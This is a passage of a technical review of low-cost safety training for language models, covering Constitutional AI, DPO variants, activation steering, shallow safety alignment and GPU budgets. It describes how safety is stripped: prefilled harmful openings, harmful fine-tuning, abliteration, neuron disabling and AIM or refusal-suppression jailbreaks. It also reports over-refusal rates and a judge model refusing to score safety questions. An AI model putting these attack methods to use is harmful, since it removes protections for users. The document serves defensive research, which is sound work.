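The next stage produces preference pairs. The SFT model writes two responses to a harmful prompt, and a feedback model receives them as options A and B with a principle for choosing the less harmful one. The probabilities it gives to A and B become the label. If it gives A a probability of 0.7, the reward model trains on

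$$-0.7\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. This loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. With a hard label of 1, training would keep widening the gap even when the feedback model had been unsure. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the soft labels. When they asked the feedback model to reason first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so they limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

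The rest is ordinary RLHF, with a reward model and PPO, so the original method reduces human labelling but not PPO's memory use. It also generates nine pieces of text per prompt (an initial response, four critiques and four revisions), or about 1.6 million for the 182,831 harmful prompts. The reward model was also trained on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so the method still relies on some human feedback.

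The SFT stage is the part a small team can run, but on its own it did not match RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the SFT model less harmful than the helpfulness-only model, but more harmful than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harm. It was also less helpful than both. After reinforcement learning, the constitutional model was the least harmful of the four.

That last comparison somewhat favors Constitutional AI. The researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, but the other model was trained on older human labels that had rewarded evasiveness.

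### A replication on Llama 3 8B

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) tried a much smaller version with DPO instead of PPO. Zhang first taught the pretrained Llama 3 8B to follow instructions, then had it critique and revise its own answers to harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset. SFT used 10,000 of the revised conversations. The SFT model then answered each harmful question twice, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer. DPO used 5,000 of these pairs.

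| Measure | Instruction-tuned model | After both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack success rate, HEx-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Attack success fell by 29 percentage points, but the trained model still answered two in five harmful requests. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, also fell, mostly in the second turn. The model also tended to repeat itself at the end of a response, such as by wishing the user a great day many times.

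Zhang traced the repetition to the SFT data, where many revised answers contained strings of emojis. The model had learned the pattern and extended it to whole sentences. Zhang suggests that small models may be unable to improve themselves this way, but one run on uncleaned data is weak evidence for that. Deleting the repeated emojis before training would be one way to test it.

Zhang did not run PPO for comparison or score the model between the SFT and DPO stages, so neither the repetition nor the loss in conversation quality can be attributed to DPO. The preference data may also have limited the safety gain. Zhang removed only the 3% of pairs on which GPT-4o had no clear preference, and this filter would keep pairs where both answers were harmful. In the Llama 2 experiments, removing such pairs raised DPO's safety rate by 9 points.

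### Self-critique in other small models

A model can only revise away a problem that it detects. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested this step alone, without training on the revisions. They gave 90 harmful prompts from the HarmBench test to four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before the test, they removed each model's refusals with abliteration, which deletes a single direction from the model's activations.

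The two models based on Llama 3.1 improved most. One of them, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, removed all the harmful content in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little because they often failed to identify their first answer as harmful. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. The ordinary Llama model often identified the harm, but then added a warning and kept the dangerous content.

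Abliteration may explain part of the difference between families. Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgements fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, whereas Llama's fell by less than a point. But Gemma lost only 2 points and still critiqued itself poorly, so the damage to Qwen can't explain all of the difference.

Bai and colleagues found that writing a critique before revising, rather than revising directly, helped smaller models more than larger ones. This gives a small team reason to keep the critique step and to read a sample of the critiques before training on the results.

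### Dependence on someone else's model

AI feedback is cheap partly because another developer has already paid to train the model that gives it. Even at a cent per comparison, Zhang's 6,000 labels would have cost \$60, whereas human preference data can cost \$100,000 or more. But OpenAI had to spend far more to train GPT-4o before it could supply those labels. Zhang also recommends having a stronger model check the revisions, which would make the small model even more dependent on stronger models.

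Using the small model as its own judge avoids this dependence but probably gives worse labels. On 438 difficult comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless answer. They expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to match reward models trained on human labels.

Training data written by another model can also carry over that model's habits. Zhang and colleagues, who developed NEST, used Llama 3 8B Instruct to write safe SFT responses for the pretrained Llama 3 8B. They warn that such chat models have usually been trained to refuse, so they asked for responses that explain the harm and redirect the user. Most of the safety knowledge came from Meta's earlier training of the Instruct model, and SFT only transferred it.

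The stronger model may also refuse the task. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that its judge, Anthropic's Claude, refused to score two of six safety questions regardless of the answer. The project's software had averaged over the other four without warning, and the same gap affected eight of its earlier reports. A team that uses a commercial judge for safety should count the judge's refusals separately.

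### Steering a model while it runs

Steering needs no feedback model, although it does need examples of safe and unsafe responses. At each layer, a token's activations form a list of numbers. If safe and unsafe responses produce different activations on average, the difference gives a direction $v$. The software can add this direction at one layer while the model generates:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

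where $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights stay the same, so setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared three steering methods with DPO in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) subtracts the average activation of unsafe examples from that of safe ones. Probe steering trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups and uses its weights as the steering direction. Flow steering trains a small neural network to move unsafe activations toward safe ones, so the change can differ from token to token.

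Finding a CAA direction takes one forward pass per example and no gradients, which is about a quarter of the arithmetic of one pass of DPO. It needs little more memory than the 16 GB that a frozen 8-billion-parameter model occupies. For a model of that size, the flow network would have roughly 50 million parameters, similar to a rank-16 LoRA adapter.

All four methods used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The researchers tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. One attack, AIM, asks the model to play an amoral character, and the other tells it not to use refusal language. Each cell gives the average over the three models before and after further SFT on 20,000 harmless instruction examples.

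| Method | Attack success, AIM | Attack success, refusal suppression | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| CAA | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% |
| Probe | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% |
| Flow | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

Before the further SFT, DPO stopped nearly all the attacks. Flow steering stopped about a quarter to a third of the attacks that had worked on the original models, while CAA and probe steering did almost nothing.

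DPO's higher over-refusal came almost entirely from the smallest model, where the rate rose from 47.6% to 69.2%. On the other two models, over-refusal averaged 7.0% with DPO, the same as without treatment. That is well below the 25% average in the comparison with Suan, but the models there had only been through general SFT, whereas Guan and colleagues started with chat models that could already refuse.

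The weak results for CAA may be due to the direction it found. When the researchers steered more strongly in that direction at one layer of Llama, attack success rose from 39% to 62% and over-refusal fell from 11.5% to 2%. The direction clearly affected refusals, but it reduced them when the goal was to make the model refuse harmful requests. The study didn't test the direction that abliteration deletes, which is known to control refusal, so it doesn't rule out better results from simple steering.

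### Data size and further training

Flow steering did best when safety data was scarce. On the smallest model, the refusal-suppression attack succeeded 34.9% of the time without treatment. With pairs that each contain one safe and one unsafe response, the results were:

| Training pairs | DPO | Flow |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
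| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Flow gained almost nothing beyond 200 pairs, while DPO kept improving. The training schedule probably exaggerates Flow's early lead. DPO made two passes through the data in batches of 256, so with 200 pairs it updated the weights only about twice. Flow made ten passes in batches of at most eight. A team with 200 good pairs should try DPO with smaller batches and more passes before concluding that steering is better.

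The choice of pairs mattered more than their number. DPO on all 63,094 pairs in the original dataset left attack success at 9.9%, compared with 0.3% for the 5,406 selected pairs. Many pairs in the full dataset don't contrast a safe response with an unsafe one.

The later SFT on harmless examples weakened every method. DPO lost the most against AIM, although it remained the safest on average. The SFT affected steering too, even though steering doesn't depend on changed weights, because it changed the activations that the steering was built for. The choice of layer made a large difference. On Llama with flow steering at layer 16, AIM's success rate fell from 15.3% before the SFT to 9.9% after it. At layer 8, it rose from 7.7% to 71.2%. Guan and colleagues reused the old steering after the SFT and didn't test whether a new CAA direction would work better, though recomputing one would take little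 compute.

A probe can also score activations for signs of a harmful answer, and the software can replace any flagged response with a refusal. On the 14-billion-parameter model trained with DPO and then with harmless examples, this cut average attack success from 50.0% to 4.2% and raised over-refusal only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Reading activations that a model has already computed adds almost no overhead, but the probe in this experiment read them from a separate 32-billion-parameter model that processed each finished response. That model alone needs 64 GB of memory in 16-bit precision.

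## Does cheaply trained safety survive attacks and further training?

Safety training done on limited hardware often does not survive attacks or further training. A model can refuse nearly every harmful request in an ordinary test, yet answer many of the same requests once someone gets it past the first few words, where it would normally refuse. A few steps of further training can have the same effect. Several new variants of DPO resist attacks much better than plain DPO and need less memory than PPO, but there is little evidence that their safety survives further training, and no good evidence that PPO's does.

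### Safety in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls a model's safety shallow when training has changed mainly the first few tokens of its responses. The paper reports that chat models begin their refusals in much the same way. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

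Such openings can make even a model without safety training look safe. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue. For the pretrained Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining text contains many refusals, so these models can already complete a refusal once it is started, and safety training only has to make them likely to start one.

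To check whether chat models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues ran the same harmful answers through chat models and their pretrained counterparts and compared the next-token probabilities at each position. The KL divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. They then made the chat models continue from the first tokens of a harmful answer. The share of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

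Anyone who runs an open model can set the first words of its response. Many attacks that work only through the prompt search for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. An ordinary safety test lets the model generate its own opening, so it doesn't reveal this vulnerability.

### Why training on whole responses can leave most of the response unchanged

The SFT and DPO losses both include every token, so it isn't obvious why the later ones should change so little.

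With SFT, part of the reason is that people don't normally write training responses that start to give dangerous instructions and then refuse, so the model never learns to recover from a bad start. The later words of an ordinary refusal also teach it little, because SFT pushes up each target token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability, and a refusal becomes easier to predict once it has begun. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove that the updates from later tokens become very small if the probabilities of those tokens approach 1. In their measurements on two pretrained Llama models, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, so later tokens would still get about half the maximum push, and the effect is probably weaker than the proof implies.

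DPO lowers the probability of the harmful response's later tokens as well as its first ones, but the size of each update depends on the margin for the whole pair. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the log-probability of the refusal's opening by 10 and lowered that of the harmful opening by 20. The margin is then 3, and the update weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.05, even if the probabilities of the later tokens haven't changed. Changes to the opening can therefore make the loss small before training has much effect on the rest.

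Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which made the models more resistant to several common attacks. Lyu and colleagues argue that models must be able to recover at any point in a response. They found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could turn the rest harmful, even after a long safe beginning. They trained models to recover from the most damaging of several such interruptions, which improved resistance to this attack and gave competitive results against others. Both methods change the training examples, so neither needs PPO.

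### Later fine-tuning

Shallow safety is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. With 64 examples per batch, six updates are about four passes through the data.

Much of this speed comes from the opening tokens. The chat model gave harmful openings a very low probability, so those tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients. Fine-tuning therefore changed the opening most, which is also where safety training had most of its effect.

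Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety, as it did for the DPO-trained models in the steering comparison. A customer who only wants to adapt a model to a new task could remove much of its safety by accident. Qi and colleagues propose a fine-tuning loss that limits how far the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response can move. This can protect a company that fine-tunes its own model or offers fine-tuning as a service, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can use an ordinary loss instead.

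### Training harder on the opening

If the opening of a response matters so much, a team could concentrate its training there. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces prefix-oriented equal-length training (POET), which cuts both responses in a preference pair to the length of the shorter one before running ordinary DPO. If a refusal has 20 tokens and the harmful answer has 200, training uses only the first 20 of each. POET adds no settings to tune, and the shorter text takes less memory and computation.

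On PKU-SafeRLHF data, POET raised the safety rate on AdvBench from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral 7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama 3 8B.

It isn't clear that the focus on early tokens caused the gain. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, POET raised DPO's score on Mistral from 12.9 to 24.7. A method that evens out response lengths by sampling tokens from anywhere in each response reached 22.4, while one that explicitly gives early tokens more weight reached only 15.1. Much of POET's benefit may therefore come from comparing equal amounts of text. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for safety.

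The safety result is also little evidence of how far into a response the safety training reaches. AdvBench's requests were undisguised, and the safety evaluation did not test attacks, later fine-tuning or over-refusal. In the example above, POET never trains the model to make the last 180 tokens of the harmful answer less likely. It could strengthen the opening refusal while leaving the model just as easy to exploit once an attacker gets past it, or easier than after ordinary DPO.

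The preference data may have contributed to the low DPO score of 45.2%. PKU-SafeRLHF labels the safer of two responses as preferred, even when both are unsafe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 of its pairs and found that 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because its labels often reflect helpfulness. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs in the two datasets.

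### Ordering the data by difficulty

Kumar and colleagues used these cleaned pairs to test a training curriculum. The model first answers every prompt once, and a small text-comparison model measures whether each answer is closer to the safe or the unsafe response in the pair. Pairs for which the model already answers safely count as easy.

DPO then runs in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. Within each stage, training draws from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and gradually expands. After each stage, the current policy becomes the reference model. This resets every margin to zero and every update weight to 0.50, so DPO updates the model at full strength again.

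The researchers used rank-16 LoRA on a single 48 GB card to train three chat models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Abliteration had already removed the models' refusals. The table gives averages over the three models, with three training runs for each method. The first column covers three tests whose prompts differ from the training data. The other two columns cover attacks that force a harmful opening or add an optimized string to the prompt.

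| Training | Harmful answers | Forced opening | Optimized string |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84.9% | 86.3% | 67.8% |
| Plain DPO | 23.5% | 45.3% | 23.9% |
| Easy-to-hard order only | 19.3% | 40.8% | 18.9% |
| Stages with new reference models only | 19.1% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
| Expanding pool only | 13.9% | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| Full curriculum | 9.9% | 22.6% | 8.8% |

The full curriculum cut the rate of harmful answers by 13.6 percentage points compared with plain DPO. Across five attacks, including three that aren't in the table, it cut the average success rate from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2%. General ability was slightly lower, with MMLU scores 1 to 3 points below those after plain DPO.

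The curriculum needs no extra model in memory during training, because a team can compute each stage's reference probabilities before the stage begins. The main experiments took 450 to 600 GPU-hours for 45 training runs and their evaluation, or roughly 10 to 13 GPU-hours per run.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the safety training affected more than the first few tokens of a response, by measuring how much it lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with plain DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum, a factor of 2.7. Across all the tokens measured, the factor was about 3. The curriculum therefore suppressed harmful text more strongly throughout the response, without shifting the effect towards later tokens. This still helps when an attacker forces the opening of a response, because the attack then depends on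 how likely the next harmful tokens are.

The curriculum's benefit depends heavily on the model. In single runs on Qwen3, it cut harmful answers by 29 points at 8 billion parameters but only 1.6 points at 1.7 billion. When training started from the original chat models instead of the abliterated ones, plain DPO already left few harmful answers, so the curriculum had little room to improve on it.

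The data mattered even more on Llama 3 8B. After plain DPO, 22% of its answers were harmful when it was trained on the cleaned pairs, but 72% were harmful when it was trained on about four times as many pairs from BeaverTails, another public dataset. The curriculum lowered the 72% only to 66%, so a team with noisy pairs would do better to clean them before reordering them.

### Balanced and reasoning-based DPO

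A model can get better at refusing plain harmful requests without getting better at resisting attacks. When Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO, its safety rate on StrongReject, a test of undisguised harmful requests, rose from 47.1% to 70.3%, but its safety rate against optimized attack strings fell from 77.0% to 65.3%. Qwen2 7B's rate against these strings fell less, and Vicuna 7B improved on both tests.

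Zhao and colleagues' balanced version of DPO addresses the overfitting they blame for DPO's weakness. It estimates how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each response, then trains less on the response with the larger reduction. If the reduction for the safe response is twice that for the unsafe one, the recommended setting gives the safe response a weight of 0.52 and the unsafe one 1.48. On Mistral, the method raised the safety rate to 73.5% on plain requests and 81.8% against the attack strings. Estimating the weights added 0.4 hours to a 1.5-hour training run on Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues tested only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so their results don't show whether over-refusal also rose.

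Another approach is to train a model to explain why a request is harmful before it refuses. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) starts with SFT on examples with written reasoning. It then generates several responses to each prompt, and a judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the final answer separately. The DPO loss puts more weight on whichever part differs more between the two responses in a pair. Separating the two can matter because a model may reason correctly and still give an unsafe answer.

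The table shows average attack success over plain requests and 20 kinds of disguise, such as persuasive framing or translation into another language.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety SFT | 26.0% | 11.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Safety SFT with reasoning | 7.6% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety SFT, then plain DPO | 9.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
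| Reasoning, then weighted DPO | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Adding reasoning made SFT much more robust, especially on Llama 2 and Mistral. Weighted DPO was also much more robust than plain DPO on those two models, but the difference was negligible on the newer Llamas. On Llama 2, almost all of the improvement over plain DPO came from translated requests, where attack success fell from 26.4% to 4.1%. On plain requests, attack success was slightly higher with weighted DPO, at 8.4% compared with 6.6%. The main comparison combines the effects of the reasoning data and the new loss, but Hu and colleagues report that on Llama 3.1 the loss still helped when both versions of DPO used the same data.

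Generating and judging the responses takes most of the time, but a team can avoid this by reusing a dataset built for another model. With pairs from Llama 2, the attack success rate was 1.7% on Llama 3.1 and 3.1% on Mistral, somewhat higher than with each model's own pairs. The finished model is also slower to run because it has to generate its reasoning before every answer.

Reasoning may move a model's weak point as well as strengthen it. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies. Training changed the token probabilities throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and changed them much less in the reply. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, although the paper reports that training also made the reply more resistant.

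### Spreading refusal through the model

Safety can depend on a small set of neurons as well as on a few tokens. Attackers who have a model's weights can disable the neurons most involved in refusal and leave its other abilities largely intact. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) shows that this works on chat models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, so large budgets haven't prevented the problem.

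The defence uses DPO to train backups for the neurons most involved in refusal. It identifies these neurons, then switches them off in groups during training, starting with the most important, so that the rest of the network has to learn to refuse without them. All the neurons are switched back on at the end. Training used 1,000 safety pairs, 850 general examples and 150 harmless prompts from XSTest.

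The table's first column gives the average success rate of ten kinds of disguised request. The next two give harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 after an attacker disables neurons or removes the direction that controls refusal. Each cell shows the result before and after the defence.

| Model | Disguised requests | Neurons disabled | Direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.6% → 13.2% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 2% → 4% |
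| Llama 3 8B | 48.3% → 17.8% | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 5% → 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1% → 33.0% | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.8% → 27.2% | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 3% → 1% |

The models improved on disguised requests even though their training data contained no examples of those disguises. The over-refusal figures are less reassuring than they look, because they come from the 100 XSTest prompts left out of training, which are very similar to the 150 that the models trained on.

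Other defences show why a team needs more than one kind of test. On Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breaker did slightly better on disguised requests, at 16.1%, but only reduced the harmfulness score from 0.84 to 0.79 under a second neuron-disabling attack. Deep Refusal resisted every attack fairly well but refused 48% of the harmless prompts.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko fully trained every layer except the first and last, so their method needs far more memory than LoRA, though much less than full PPO. They excluded harmful fine-tuning from the attacks they considered. Kumar and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did not test their models after further training either, so the models' better resistance to prompt attacks may not survive it.

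### Are PPO-trained models less fragile?

None of these studies trained the same model with both PPO and a method that needs less compute, then compared how well the safety training held up. Researchers have shown that safety training done with the lower-compute methods is fragile, but not that the fragility is specific to those methods.

Safety trained with PPO can also be lost in further training. Meta used PPO, along with SFT and rejection sampling, to train Llama-2-7B-Chat, which lost nearly all its safety in six updates. A version trained with DPO might have done better or worse.

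In theory, PPO's objective should produce deep safety because it also rewards recovery in responses that start badly. DPO's objective has the same optimum. Suppose the reference model refuses 1% of the time after a harmful opening, and the reward model scores this recovery 1 point above full compliance. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of recovery by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it would recover 99.6% of the time.

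Training doesn't reach this optimum because it provides too few relevant examples. Qi and colleagues point out that RLHF scores only responses that the model generates. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever generates a harmful opening, so it is almost never trained to recover from one. If it opened harmfully once in 100,000 responses, a run of 300 updates with 512 responses each would contain one or two such cases.

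PPO's critic gives each token its own advantage, which could help, but *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that this signal is often weak in practice. If the reward arrives only at the end and the critic's forecasts are much smaller than the reward, nearly all the advantages have the same sign, so PPO makes the whole response more likely or less likely. A well-trained critic would distinguish better between tokens, but it would still assess only text that the policy had generated. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that SFT, RLHF and DPO all concentrate learning on early tokens, because each early token affects the prediction of every later one. This argument is about the structure of the losses, so it can't show whether the effect is equally strong in all three methods.

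Training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples directly teaches a model to turn back partway through a harmful answer, without a reward model or a critic. A team could add this missing practice to PPO by starting some responses partway through a harmful answer and rewarding the model for turning back.

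## What can a small team run on a given budget?

For an 8-billion-parameter model, a small DPO project on one 24 GB GPU costs about \$110 in rented computing, and PPO with LoRA on one 80 GB GPU costs about \$650. Full PPO on eight 80 GB GPUs costs about \$1,100 for short dialogue and more than \$13,000 for long written reasoning. These totals include five trial runs, three final runs and a safety evaluation of every model, but not salaries or human labelling.

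Published work gives a rough idea of what hardware small teams have. Kumar and colleagues used one 48 GB card, Cherednichenko and Klypa one 96 GB card, Haldar and colleagues one 141 GB card, and Lee and colleagues two 80 GB cards for their timing comparison. These examples probably overstate what a typical team has, since teams without the hardware to run an experiment don't publish results from it.

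### The cost of a whole project

The hourly rates below come from *GPU Cloud Pricing*, the late-2026 price list of Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs. The running times are estimates.

| | DPO with LoRA, one 24 GB card | PPO with LoRA, one 80 GB card | Full PPO, eight 80 GB cards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Card | RTX 4090 | A100 SXM | A100 SXM |
| Price per hour | \$0.89 | \$2.19 | \$17.52 |
| GPU-hours per run | 15 | 35 | 60 |
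| GPU-hours for eight runs | 120 | 280 | 480 |
| Reward model, two attempts | None | 8 | 8 |
| Safety evaluation | Included | 8 | 8 |
| Total GPU-hours | 120 | 296 | 496 |
| Total cost | \$107 | \$648 | \$1,086 |

The DPO estimate takes the 10 to 13 GPU-hours that Kumar and colleagues needed per run, including evaluation, and adds some time for the smaller card. The LoRA estimate assumes 300 steps of 64 responses, at the 6.5 seconds per response that Hydra-PPO took in 2023. Generation software has become much faster since then, so the LoRA estimate of 35 hours is probably too high.

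The full PPO estimate assumes 300 steps of 512 responses, each up to 256 tokens long. The timings from Li and colleagues are for a model half the size of the one assumed here, and they leave out the two frozen models. Adjusting for both differences and scaling to this amount of text gives about 30 GPU-hours. The table lists twice that, because prompts add tokens and short responses tend to use the hardware less efficiently.

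Training the reward model on 30,000 pairs, with 500 tokens per response, would take about four hours on an A100 running at a third of its peak speed. The table includes two attempts because the first model may be inaccurate on responses from the team's own policy.

Li and colleagues reviewed 74 PPO runs, of which 31 failed. At that rate, a team should expect about two of its five trial runs to fail. The three final runs use identical settings but different random seeds, which determine the random choices in training. If one of them fails, the failure belongs in the results, because replacing it with another seed would make the method look more stable than it is.

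Evaluation takes little compute by comparison. The table includes one GPU-hour per model for generating and judging 2,000 answers. If the true attack success rate is 10%, a test with 200 harmful prompts has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and one with 2,000 has a standard error of 0.7. But adding prompts doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so it can't replace the repeated seeds.

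Response length changes the total far more than any of these allowances. At the lengths Li and colleagues used, one PPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model would take roughly 776 GPU-hours and cost \$1,700. Eight runs would cost \$13,600 and occupy the eight-card machine for 32 days, not counting the reward and reference models.

Prices are also rising. Gopal and Jayaprakash reported in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* (September 2026) that Nebius, another rental company, would charge 17% to 21% more for some GPUs from October, its second increase in three months. A team can save money on Runpod's Community Cloud, where the same A100 starts at \$1.39 an hour. At that rate, the LoRA-PPO project would cost \$411.

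### One 24 GB card

SFT, DPO, iterative DPO and steering all fit on a 24 GB card. With the base model in 4 bits and rank-16 adapters, about 17 GB is left for processing text. Four preference pairs, with 768 tokens per prompt and response combined, need about 8 GB of that. Gradient accumulation over eight such groups gives a batch of 32 pairs.

GRPO also fits a small budget. Unsloth is an open-source library for training with little memory. Its developers' *Reinforcement Learning GRPO with 7x Longer Context* reports a 32,000-token context for an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on a 24 GB card, using 4-bit LoRA. Other Unsloth documentation says that 15 GB is enough for models with up to 17 billion parameters. Newer consumer cards can also use 8-bit weights. According to Unsloth's *FP8 Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen3-8B fits in 16 GB in that format, and generation runs about 1.4 times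 as fast.

These are the developers' own figures, and they show which setups fit in memory, not how well those setups train. Unsloth's *Memory Efficient RL* reports a test on a free-tier T4 card in which a 4-billion-parameter model completed 40 GRPO steps in 40 minutes. At that speed, 300 steps would take five hours. But the test generated only two responses per prompt, the minimum for GRPO. If a model answers safely 90% of the time, only 18% of groups of two contain both a safe and an unsafe response, compared with 57% of groups of eight. A team with spare memory should therefore generate more responses per prompt before it generates longer ones.

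Adding an 8-billion-parameter reward model in 4 bits takes about 6 GB of memory, which leaves roughly 11 GB for text. At 768 tokens per sequence, the cache for 32 responses takes about 3 GB, so four prompts with eight responses each would fit.

PPO is possible in principle, because one shared 4-bit base with separate adapters for each role takes only 7 GB, but a team would probably have to write much of the code for this itself. The standard libraries differ in whether they support LoRA with PPO. *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support*, a guide for the open-source reinforcement learning library verl, says that LoRA works in verl's PPO trainer. OpenRLHF, another such library, runs PPO with the Ray system and generates responses with vLLM, a fast generation engine. Its documentation says that this combination does not support LoRA, so OpenRLHF is a poor choice for a single consumer card.

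### One 80 GB card

An 80 GB card makes reinforcement learning with 16-bit weights practical, but the memory available for text depends heavily on the software. Unsloth describes a typical setup that gives generation 16 GB for weights and 24 GB for its cache, and gives training another 16 GB for weights and 24 GB for everything else. If both share one copy of the weights and take turns using the remaining memory, each has 64 GB during its turn. For a model with the layout of Llama 3.1 8B, that raises the cache's capacity from about 180,000 tokens to 490,000. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model would take 16 GB of this space unless the team unloaded it between uses.

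verl's *Hardware Resource Needed for RL* (2025) lists the smallest setups that contributors had tested by June 2025:

| Qwen model | GRPO with LoRA | Full GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | One H100, maximum batch of 16 | Two H800s |
| 14 billion | Two H100s, maximum batch of 116 | Four H800s |
| 32 billion | Four H100s, maximum batch of 180 | Eight H20s |
| 70 or 72 billion | Eight H100s, maximum batch of 176 | 32 H800s or 32 H20s |

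The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market and also has 80 GB of memory. The 7-billion-parameter batch looks small compared with the others, so it may reflect one contributor's settings more than a real limit. Unsloth reports that Llama 3.1 8B used 54.3 GB with eight responses per prompt and a context of 20,000 tokens, while a standard implementation would have needed 510.8 GB.

Short safety dialogues need far fewer tokens than that. Unsloth also says that Hugging Face's TRL library could handle only 1,024 tokens in a similar LoRA setup with an 8-billion-parameter model. Unsloth is comparing its own product with an alternative, but even 1,024 tokens would fit a 500-token prompt and a 500-token response. The two libraries also work together, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains how to use Unsloth for 4-bit LoRA, 16-bit LoRA or full fine-tuning. It recommends starting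 with 2,048 tokens.

For PPO with LoRA, Hydra-PPO's measurements suggest processing four 800-token sequences at a time. A team can still use 64 responses per update by accumulating gradients. Four separate 8-billion-parameter models with rank-16 adapters also fit, but they take up 65 GB, which would leave only about 15 GB for generation and training.

### One machine with eight 80 GB cards

Full PPO needs 288 GB for its models. Eight 80 GB cards have 640 GB in total, which leaves 44 GB per card for text and the generation software. That is enough for the 512 responses of 256 tokens that Xu and colleagues used in dialogue training.

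Whether one machine is enough depends on how the library places the models. The Llama 3 8B example in OpenRLHF's *Multi-node Training* puts the policy and reference model on four GPUs, the critic and reward model on another four, and generation on eight more, for a total of 16 GPUs, or two machines. The setup in OpenRLHF's *Hybrid Engine* guide lets all the models share eight GPUs. Generation and training take turns, and each releases most of its memory while the other runs. The guide recommends starting with half of each GPU's memory for generation and increasing the share if training is stable.

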